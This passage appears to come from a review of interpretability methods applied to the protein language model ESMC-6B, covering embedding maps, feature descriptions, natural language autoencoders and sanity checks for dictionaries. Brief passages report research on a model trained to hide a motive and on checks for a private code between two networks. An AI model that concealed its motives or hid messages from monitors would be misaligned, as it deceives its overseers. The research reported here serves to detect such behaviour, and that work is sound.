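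Most such maps use one of two methods, t-SNE or UMAP. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out how t-SNE works. It first turns the distances between the original points x into similarities p that add up to 1 over all pairs:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)
pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / n

Here n is the number of points, k runs over all points except i, and σᵢ sets how far away a point can be and still count as near to point i. The method then gives each point a position y on the map and computes a second set of similarities, q, in which each pair's share is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). It moves the points around to reduce the mismatch

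D = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another, whereas 2,560 dimensions can hold 2,561. Four equally distant features form six pairs, so each p is 1/6. If t-SNE places them at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each side has a q of 0.19, each diagonal has a q of 0.125, and D is 0.017. If it places all four on the same spot, every q is 1/6 and D is zero. A single dot is therefore the best possible map of these four features by t-SNE's measure. Li and Mossel prove that the same is true for any larger number of equally distant features.

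A dictionary may come close to this case, because directions nearly at right angles to one another are also nearly equidistant. If every cosine lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the distances between unit-length directions all lie between 1.34 and 1.48. Li and Mossel show that for many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best t-SNE map squeezes almost all of them into a tiny area. In practice the software usually stops at some other arrangement, often one with visible clusters. Zooming in doesn't help either, because any flat map of that many random points puts most of them next to a point that was originally far away.

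Related features have similar directions rather than random ones, and a map can use this. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, explains that t-SNE and UMAP are designed only to keep neighbours together, not to reproduce all the distances. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter, and that tightness is partly a product of the method.

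A flat map can't always keep even neighbouring points together. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved that for the great majority of possible neighbour patterns, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the points form clear clusters. The growth is slow, and their general lower bound is only about two dimensions for 16,384 points, so by itself it doesn't rule out a decent flat map of a dictionary. An older result that they cite sets a much higher minimum for maps that use ordinary straight-line distances and allow every neighbour to be recovered exactly. Nearly all patterns then need at least one dimension for every 15 points, or about 1,100 for this dictionary. Real features are more orderly than a typical random pattern, so measuring a particular map's errors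 may be the only way to find out how good it is.

Biologists have had this argument over maps of single cells, where each cell is described by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found the distortions so extensive that they considered such maps counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion relied on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that the maps don't preserve distances, but used measures of neighbourhoods and cell classes to show that the maps can still carry biological information. Their reply convincingly defends using maps to spot groups of similar cells, but it doesn't support treating the gaps between groups as measures of how much they differ. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear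 data embeddings* presents software that shows users where a map is distorted, and lists nonexistent paths and exaggerated differences between clusters as common errors.

A scientist could still use a map of ESMC-6B's dictionary to guess that an unfamiliar entry is related to metal binding. One line of code can then check the guess by computing the angle between the entry's direction and the metal-binding direction in the original 2,560 dimensions.

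### The ESM Atlas as a map of proteins

The largest display built on ESMC-6B's dictionary, Biohub's *ESM Atlas*, shows proteins instead of features. It covers about 6.8 billion proteins, includes predicted structures for 1.1 billion of them, and groups proteins with similar features into 7.7 million clusters. To compare proteins of different lengths, Biohub pools each feature's activity along the whole sequence, which gives every protein a single list of 16,384 numbers.

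This is useful for searching. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes how people can find proteins that share features even when their sequences have diverged widely or they evolved the same characteristics independently. When it announced the Atlas, Biohub reported evolutionary links, missing from existing databases, between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. Our scientist could look up proteins with similar features and check whether they also have a histidine in the corresponding place. But pooling discards positions, so a protein's list can show that the metal-binding entry was active somewhere in the protein, but not that it was active at the histidine. Reading the whole Atlas is also impractical, since its 7.7 million clusters would take 64 working years at a minute each.

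Which features a user notices first can depend on a weighting that Biohub offers:

weighted activation = (activation / maximum) × log(N / f)

Here N is the number of proteins in a large reference database, f is the number in which the feature is active, and the maximum is the feature's highest activation in that database. A feature active in one protein in 100,000 gets five times the weight of a feature active in one in ten. A feature active in every protein gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so it drops out of the ranking however strongly it activates. This weighting makes sense for telling proteins apart, but it would hide whatever ESMC-6B has learned about properties that all proteins share.

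The layout also depends on how one measures similarity. The web page *ESM Atlas proteins, mapped with TMAP* shows two maps of the same 50,000 proteins, one based on a smaller ESMC model's activation vectors and the other on dictionary features. The two look quite different. Neither has to be wrong, but a user who saw only one could easily mistake its arrangement for a fact about the proteins.

### Images synthesised to excite a neuron

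Researchers can try to make each feature quick to understand instead of showing all the features at once. In image networks, they often do this by synthesising a picture that a neuron responds to strongly. They start with random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. For a neuron that responds to feathers, the result may be a picture full of feathery texture.

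Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that pictures synthesised to show what a neuron detects can be unrelated to how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. They added a small circuit to the image network InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthesised pictures. One unit responded to feathers in photographs, but the picture synthesised for it showed a donut. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the pictures for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

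Geirhos and colleagues rigged these networks on purpose, so the experiments show only that the pictures can mislead. The team therefore also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a synthesised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is stronger evidence against the method, though it covers only pictures made for the network's last layer.

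Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better methods of synthesising pictures would not remove the difficulty. A synthesised picture shows where a neuron's activation is highest, and many different functions have their highest point in the same place. Suppose that two neurons in a protein model both reach 1 at a perfect zinc finger and 0 at a chain made only of alanine. For every other sequence, one might stay near 0 and the other near 0.9. Someone who saw only the two extreme sequences could not tell these neurons apart. The proof covers neural networks in general and even some very simple functions, unless one knows a lot about the function beforehand. They recommend using the pictures to explore but not to confirm anything.

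One could synthesise an amino acid sequence for an entry in ESMC-6B's dictionary in the same way. Their test would be worth repeating, to check whether the sequence and natural proteins that activate the entry also produce similar activations in earlier layers.

In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI introduced activation atlases, which combine synthesised pictures with a flat map. They collected activation vectors from a million photographs, arranged them on a plane, and divided the plane into a grid. For each square, they averaged the vectors and synthesised a picture to match. The result looks like a landscape in which one kind of object blends into another, and it gives a quick impression of what a layer responds to. It has the faults of both methods, and averaging adds another. In the difference network from the first section, opposite charges give the activation vectors (2, 0) and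 (0, 2), depending on their order. If both landed in the same square, the atlas would show a picture for their average, (1, 1), which no pair of charges produces.

### Lists of the strongest examples

Using real examples avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. Researchers run a large collection of texts or proteins through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a neuron or dictionary entry, and look for what the top ones have in common. Most searchable collections of features show these top examples for each feature.

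Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that what a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the collection of text examined. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of BERT, an early language model from Google, asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at just one collection would have formed a clear but misleading description of the neuron.

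The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Two people looked at each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

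Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. They suggest that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space and that sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. If so, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction.

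The tie between neurons and random directions is less damaging than it looks, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in BERT's final activation vector for a sentence. There was less reason to expect clear meanings from these than from the neurons inside BERT's MLP blocks. The change in apparent meaning from one collection to another is more troubling for users of a dictionary, because it could affect any direction. Biohub's descriptions rely on top examples from Swiss-Prot, a database of well-studied proteins, so an entry might look quite different if the examples came from soil bacteria that nobody has grown in a laboratory.

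A list of top examples also leaves out a feature's weaker activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionary features commonly have a clear focus at their strongest activations and become noisier at weaker ones. One feature was most active on "bombs" and "weapons", but at weaker activations it also responded to "troops", "threat" and the "states" in "autonomous states". Whether that matters depends on how much the network uses weak activations. The 2026 work on neurons suggests that strong activations have most of the influence, but this would need a separate check for a protein model. Showing examples from the whole range, and from several collections, takes little extra work and guards against both problems, though it makes each entry take longer than a minute.

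### Point clouds for 24 entries

Every display so far treats each entry as a separate item, which works poorly for circles and curves. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explains that no single entry covers such a shape, though a group of entries can be enough to reconstruct it.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the entries so that a single one could represent a whole shape. An ordinary entry scores an activation vector with a weighted sum of its numbers, while theirs use products of such sums. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the score x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for every day, so one entry can represent the whole week. They found that shapes with several dimensions are very common in language models, and that entries of this kind reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately. Autoencoders built on different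 assumptions about the shapes found the same overall subspace but divided it into different entries, which is one more reason not to treat the number of entries as the number of features.

In August 2026, Dooms posted a similar display of ESMC-6B, Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds*. It shows 24 entries from a dictionary for layer 60, each as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Each point is one amino acid from one protein. Amino acids are sampled in proportion to the square of the entry's activation on them, so one with twice the activation is four times as likely to appear. The axes are the three directions in which the points vary most.

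In a typical cloud, most points crowd together in the middle and a few arms stick out. To separate the two, Goodfire fits a bell-shaped distribution to the middle and draws a boundary so that at most 10% of the points beyond it could have come from the middle by chance. It then groups the points outside the boundary by direction into two to six arms and labels each arm using existing protein databases. A label's score is the share of the arm's annotated amino acids that carry that label, divided by the same share in the entry's other arms.

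The labels describe only the arms, which hold a median of 27.5% of an entry's points. The rest lie in the middle, which the display leaves grey. A viewer who reads every label therefore learns something about roughly a quarter of the points in a typical cloud, and those points are already skewed toward strong activations.

One arm of entry 8177 shows how much a label can weaken on new data. About 30.1% of its annotated amino acids belong to a protein region called DUF1214, against 0.7% in the other arms, which gives a score of 44. Goodfire had worked out the arms on half of the proteins, and on the other half the score was 16. Such ratios are unstable when the lower number is small, and a rise from 0.7% to 1.9% in the other arms would be enough to bring the score down to 16. Even 16 may be slightly too high, because the held-out half also helped to decide how many arms to draw and which labels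 to report, but it is still a strong association. The sizes of the arms were much steadier, changing by a median of 1.5 percentage points between the halves, so the shapes seem more reliable than the labels.

"DUF" stands for "domain of unknown function", a region that recurs in many proteins but has no known function. From this label, a biologist knows where to look but not what ESMC-6B has learned about the region. The scores also exclude amino acids that have no annotation, where an undiscovered property would probably be most common. Goodfire notes that it never edited the model, so the labels show what occurs together, not what the entries cause.

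One entry is numbered 8177, so the dictionary must have thousands of entries, and the 24 on display are less than 0.3% of them. Showing an entry in more detail also gives people more to read. If each of the 16,384 entries in Biohub's dictionary had two to six arms, people would have roughly 33,000 to 98,000 arms to understand in one layer, not counting the middles.

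## Having machines describe the features

People can't read every entry in every dictionary for ESMC-6B, but a language model can read millions of examples quickly. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Others have since applied the approach to dictionary features, including those of protein models.

### Writing a description from examples

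Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline of this kind at the research group EleutherAI. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and recorded where each dictionary feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked which tokens it was active on and how strongly. They gave the passages to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for a short description of what the marked tokens had in common. One description was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

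Having a machine describe features costs about $200 per million. If protein features cost the same to describe as text features, a machine could describe one dictionary for each of ESMC-6B's 80 layers for about $260, a job that would take a person 11 years.

### Scoring the description

A description can sound right and still be wrong, so researchers test whether it predicts where the feature is active. In the original method, called simulation, a second language model is given only the description and a new passage, and estimates the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

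Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the estimates are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the estimates miss the weaker activation. Simulation is also expensive, so Paulo and colleagues developed cheaper methods. The costs below are for 100 passages per feature.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
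| Simulation | Estimates the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole passage activates the feature | $588 |
| Embedding | Ranks passages by how similar they are to the description | about $50 |

Writing the descriptions costs about $20 per 100,000 features, and checking them by fuzzing or detection costs roughly 30 times as much. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of the descriptions.

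In the main tests, half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74. By this measure, a 2024 language model described features of text as well as people did.

These scores can still make a description look better than it is, because features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues report that most are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and a scorer using its description is right 74% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the scorer would correctly pick 74 of the 100 active ones but also about 26,000 inactive ones, so the description would be nearly useless for finding the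 feature in ordinary text.

The same description can also score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature was active on words such as "is" in certain formal sentences, and its description mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a scorer who sees a marked "is" can tell that it fits. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because it didn't specify which sentences activate the feature.

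### Strong activations, weak activations and effects

The choice of examples affects the description. Given only the strongest examples of one feature, Llama described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

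Including weak examples can also make a description worse, though. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to an accurate description that scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average the wider range helped slightly, but no way of choosing examples worked best for every feature.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B promotes words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, Paulo and colleagues raised the feature's activity and showed the describing model which words became more likely. They then scored the description z by comparing text that Gemma wrote with and without the change:

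S = average of log p(z | changed text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the description after reading the text. If the changed text raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the difference in log p is log 5, or about 1.6. A large enough change to a feature could make Gemma repeat a single word, and that text would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared features using only changes that shifted Gemma's output probabilities by the same amount.

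Descriptions of real dictionary features scored higher than descriptions of random features. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem impossible to describe from their inputs have a simple effect on the output.

More recent systems let the describing model test its own explanations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations of a feature, write texts to distinguish between them, and revise the explanations. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in one attempt. But a similar procedure costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, according to the post *automating interpretability with agents*. At that rate, describing the features in one ESMC-6B dictionary would cost $6,400 to $28,000, and doing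 so for a dictionary at every layer would cost $0.5 million to $2.2 million.

Free-text descriptions are also hard to compare, because two of them can word the same pattern differently. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a small structured language. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, which made it possible to measure how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer.

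### The descriptions of ESMC-6B's dictionary

Language models have written descriptions of protein features since at least *InterPLM* (2024), which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For ESMC-6B, Biohub used AI agents to match each of the 16,384 entries in its main layer 60 dictionary to known biology from protein databases. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.

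Biohub published the results as a table, *ESMC SAE Features*. Each entry has a summary, a longer description, and a list of typical protein families. Entry 0, for example, describes a feature that is active mainly on the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in enzymes that cut certain phosphate compounds, but also on similar stretches of acidic amino acids that bind magnesium.

The agents also assigned each entry to one of 14 categories. Hu and colleagues give the sizes of eleven:

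| What the entries in the category describe | Entries |
|---|---|
| Structural motifs (small recurring shapes) | 3,096 |
| Binding sites for metal ions and other small partners | 2,984 |
| Domains (larger units that recur in many proteins) | 2,254 |
| Segments associated with cell membranes | 1,938 |
| Disordered regions | 1,431 |
| Catalysis | 1,189 |
| Sites of interaction | 1,003 |
| Stretches unusually rich in certain amino acids | 967 |
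| Chemical changes made after the cell has built the protein | 698 |
| Repeated segments | 284 |
| Short patterns in the sequence | 269 |

That leaves 271 entries for the other three categories. The counts depend on how the categories are defined. The disorder category has more than twice as many entries as the 686 that the podcast notes in the previous section gave for disordered regions. An entry for zinc fingers could reasonably go under binding sites, structural motifs or domains, but it can have only one category.

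The table has no column for how well each description predicts activations, so a reader can't tell from it which descriptions to trust. It does list the 20 Swiss-Prot proteins and the 100 proteins from UniRef90, a much larger database, that activate each entry most strongly. But even the rarest entry is active in about 1.4 million UniRef90 proteins, so the 100 listed are less than 0.01% of them and include only the strongest activations. A description that fits all 100 could still be wrong about most of the proteins in which the entry is active.

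Hu and colleagues partly checked the descriptions by finding the entries that best separate seven broad classes of enzyme and reading their descriptions. The best entry for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, had a description of a catalytic site typical of many hydrolases. The best entry for translocases, which move substances across membranes, had a description of bundles of helices that cross a membrane. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because the descriptions and the enzyme classes both draw on protein databases. Hu and colleagues warn that the descriptions may contain errors or oversimplifications, and recommend that experts review the most important ones.

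A stricter check would use evidence that doesn't depend on existing labels. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compared features with more than 20 sources of annotation and also aligned the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature was active. If those regions have the same shape in unrelated proteins, the feature probably tracks a real property of those proteins, regardless of how a language model describes it.

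### Translating activation vectors into text

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in text without a dictionary of features. Like a sparse autoencoder, they compress an activation vector and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of scores.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model that they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation vector h and writes a text about it. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the error

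‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and describe what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the corresponding vectors, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. At this stage the explained variance was typically 30–40%.

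In the next stage, the verbaliser writes several texts for each vector, and training rewards the texts that let the reconstructor get closest to the original vector. The reconstructor learns from the same texts. This stage raised the explained variance to 60–80%. The texts also became more useful for recovering facts that the researchers knew the vectors should contain, though some of these gains were small.

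This training doesn't require the texts to be true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and some early runs without the initial summaries did drift into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points, and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

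Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's text mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activation vector. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

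The texts regularly contain false statements. In the rabbit example, one text mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. General statements about the topic were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, advises reading for themes and confirming any finding by other methods.

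Invented details about the input are easy to catch by comparing the text with the input. Errors about the model's internal state are much harder to catch, because there is nothing equally simple to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list other limits too:

- The verbaliser is itself a large network, so nobody can tell which part of the vector led to a given statement. It might also infer things that the vector doesn't contain.
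- Some information may be impossible for the model to put into words.
- The texts don't show how features are arranged, how they combine across layers, or what algorithm the model uses.
- Training on a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each vector requires about 500 tokens of output.

At that length, one layer's texts for the 238-residue green fluorescent protein would total about 119,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

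In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed dictionary directions to the verbaliser instead of ordinary activation vectors. It produced reasonable descriptions of some directions, at lower cost than asking a leading language model. They call the experiment very unscientific and don't know why it works when it does.

### Examples that fit more than one description

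Models that are better at describing features will make fewer mistakes, but some difficulties come from the examples they are given as evidence. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies a distinction from the philosophy of language between a concept's extension, the things it applies to, and its meaning. Examples show only part of the extension, and many meanings can fit the same examples.

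In a network trained to recognise scenes such as hangars, researchers found a neuron that seemed to detect airplanes. But as Räz points out, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. The two nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so showing the network more photographs of planes would not reveal which one it detects.

Proteins have many such overlaps. Suppose the strongest examples for an entry in ESMC-6B's dictionary are all histidines that hold a zinc ion in a zinc finger. "Binds zinc", "binds a metal" and "histidine a certain distance after two cysteines" would all fit these examples. A describing model will probably output "binds zinc", because databases label such histidines that way, but the entry might respond only to the spacing.

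Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial data in which one candidate concept is present without the others. ESMC-6B accepts any sequence, so this is easy to try. A scientist could keep the cysteines and histidine in place but replace the amino acids that hold the fold together. If the entry remains just as active, it probably tracks the spacing. An agent could write and run hundreds of such tests, which is a good reason to prefer agents to descriptions written in one attempt. But any finite set of tests will leave some alternatives open, and the network may respond oddly to sequences unlike any in nature.

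### Features outside the describer's vocabulary

Testing can only compare descriptions that someone has proposed. Räz takes up an argument by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, often called the bad lot argument, that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on the list. The method that found the airplane neuron works from a fixed list of concepts, so it can't detect concepts outside that list.

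A language model is less restricted, because it can combine familiar words to describe something that has no name. It could write "a lysine two positions before a tight turn, mostly in proteins from heat-loving bacteria", and the description could be accurate even if no biologist had noticed that pattern. It might be able to describe some of Boge's Actually Smart Hans features, which networks use successfully but people fail to recognise, in this way. Others might take pages of conditions to describe, as planetary orbits would for someone with no concept of an ellipse.

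The ESMC-6B descriptions have less of this freedom, because Biohub's agents match entries to biology already in databases. An entry for an undiscovered property might get the name of a known property that often occurs with it. Its score would then be low, but a low score could also mean that the entry is a meaningless mixture. The scores can therefore help find candidates for discovery, but they can't show which ones are real.

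Natural language autoencoders are also harder to apply to scientific models. When the model being studied is a language model, the verbaliser starts as a copy of it, so it already connects the activation vectors with words. ESMC-6B outputs amino acids, and a climate model outputs quantities such as temperature and pressure, so a copy of either couldn't write English. The verbaliser would have to be a different model that learns what the vectors mean. It could learn from pairs of activation vectors and database text, but it would then learn only what biologists or climate scientists have already written down.

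Training for reconstruction might eventually go beyond those texts, but with proteins the verbaliser could take a shortcut and write out the amino acid sequence, from which a good reconstructor could compute the vector. In Anthropic's experiments, the passages were longer than the 500-token texts, so the verbaliser could not copy a whole passage. Many proteins, however, would fit within 500 tokens. Copying the sequence would allow an excellent reconstruction without explaining anything, so the training would need some way to prevent it.

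### Whether 16,384 correct sentences would amount to a survey

If all these problems were solved and every entry in the dictionary had a correct 100-word description, a person could read all 1.6 million words in about three weeks. But a survey also requires understanding how the features fit together.

Correct descriptions of a network's features can leave out how the network combines them, as the two-charge network from the first section shows. Its neuron n₁ is active when the first charge is positive and the second negative, and n₂ is active in the reverse case. The network adds the two activations, so its output shows whether the charges attract. If it subtracted n₂ from n₁ instead, the output would show which charge was positive, and the descriptions of both neurons would still be correct. For each entry, Biohub's table lists the ten entries with the closest directions, but similar directions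 don't show how the network combines the entries.

One could reasonably reply that few scientists need a survey. Only 64 dictionary entries can be active at any one amino acid, so the scientist studying the histidine can read every relevant description from layer 60 in about an hour. If a tenth of the descriptions were wrong, that would be about six of the 64, and the scientist could test the few that seemed to matter.

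Machines can also search and summarise the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI's web page about its pipeline, reports that comparing descriptions across separately trained dictionaries showed nearby layers to be highly similar, without anyone having to read millions of descriptions. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub says that agents make pretty good guesses about an uncharacterised protein's function when given the descriptions of its active features. This is a developer's impression, and convincing evidence would require laboratory tests of the guesses.

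Anthropic ran a similar test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor that could read the natural language autoencoder's texts identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Search and summary may therefore be enough for someone who wants to know which entries concern metal binding, or which are active at a particular histidine. They are least reliable for finding properties that nobody has named, because a search can only find entries whose descriptions mention the property. A better way to look for new biology would be to score all 16,384 descriptions on how well they predict their entries' activity on new proteins, and start with the entries that score worst.

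## Testing whether the features and their descriptions are real

A good description score doesn't prove that an entry reflects something the network has learned, because partly random dictionaries and even untrained networks can score nearly as well as fully trained ones. Relying on an entry therefore requires controls, and it makes sense to test the method first, then the dictionary, then the entry itself.

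### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of ESMC-6B's true features to compare with Biohub's dictionary. But researchers can invent features, mix them into artificial activation vectors, and see whether an autoencoder finds them again. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector as

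x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. Each vector contained about 20 features on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data exactly.

In the more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the nested type recovered only 7–9%.

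Both figures can be true because a few common features account for most of the activity. The frequencies were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common features, making up a fraction s of the total, produce roughly 1 − 10^(−4.3s) of all activity. For s = 0.08, that is 55%. An autoencoder that finds only the most common 8% of features can therefore explain more than half of the variance, and finding any one of the others would add very little.

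The rest of the 71% can come from wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically accounts for about a tenth of its squared length. If each entry removes a tenth of what remains, 20 entries remove 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A real encoder selects entries less effectively than this, but it can still get a respectable score without the true features. In a simpler version of the test, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features to a cosine above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

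The ranking of designs seems fragile, although this result looks good for Biohub, which uses TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that nested dictionaries came closest to the true features in their artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four types on that data, nested dictionaries came last and TopK came first, possibly because the two teams used different training settings.

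A user of ESMC-6B could run the same test with 2,560 dimensions, 16,384 features and 64 active entries. This should be easier than the published version, since it has about 6 features per dimension instead of 32. A failure would be a strong reason to distrust the settings. A success would show only that the method works on features like the invented ones, which, unlike real features, occurred independently of one another.

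### Dictionaries with random parts

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones:

- In the frozen decoder, each entry keeps the random direction it started with, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that score each activation vector stay random, so training can change an entry's direction and its threshold but not the pattern it responds to.

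The researchers trained all of these on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries each, and ran standard tests on them. The interpretability test measures how well a machine-written description predicts which passages activate an entry. The probing test measures how well the single best entry detects a property such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers copy selected entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

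The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained dictionary. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries show:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
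| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines are also less random than they sound. Suppose r is an entry's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it. The soft-frozen decoder allows the entry to move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any entry can reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out partial matches like the one above.

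Partial matches can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers required each entry to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with any feature at right angles to that direction could not exceed about 0.31. Editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. But the encoder was still free to learn, so the entries may have responded to real properties even though their directions were nearly random. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The safest conclusion is that a dictionary can do well on these tests even when half of it has learned almost nothing.

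Training one of these dictionaries took about 12 hours on a single high-end processor, so someone with Biohub's activation vectors could probably train a soft-frozen version too. They could then have the same AI agents describe its entries and see how much better the real dictionary does.

### Networks that have learned nothing

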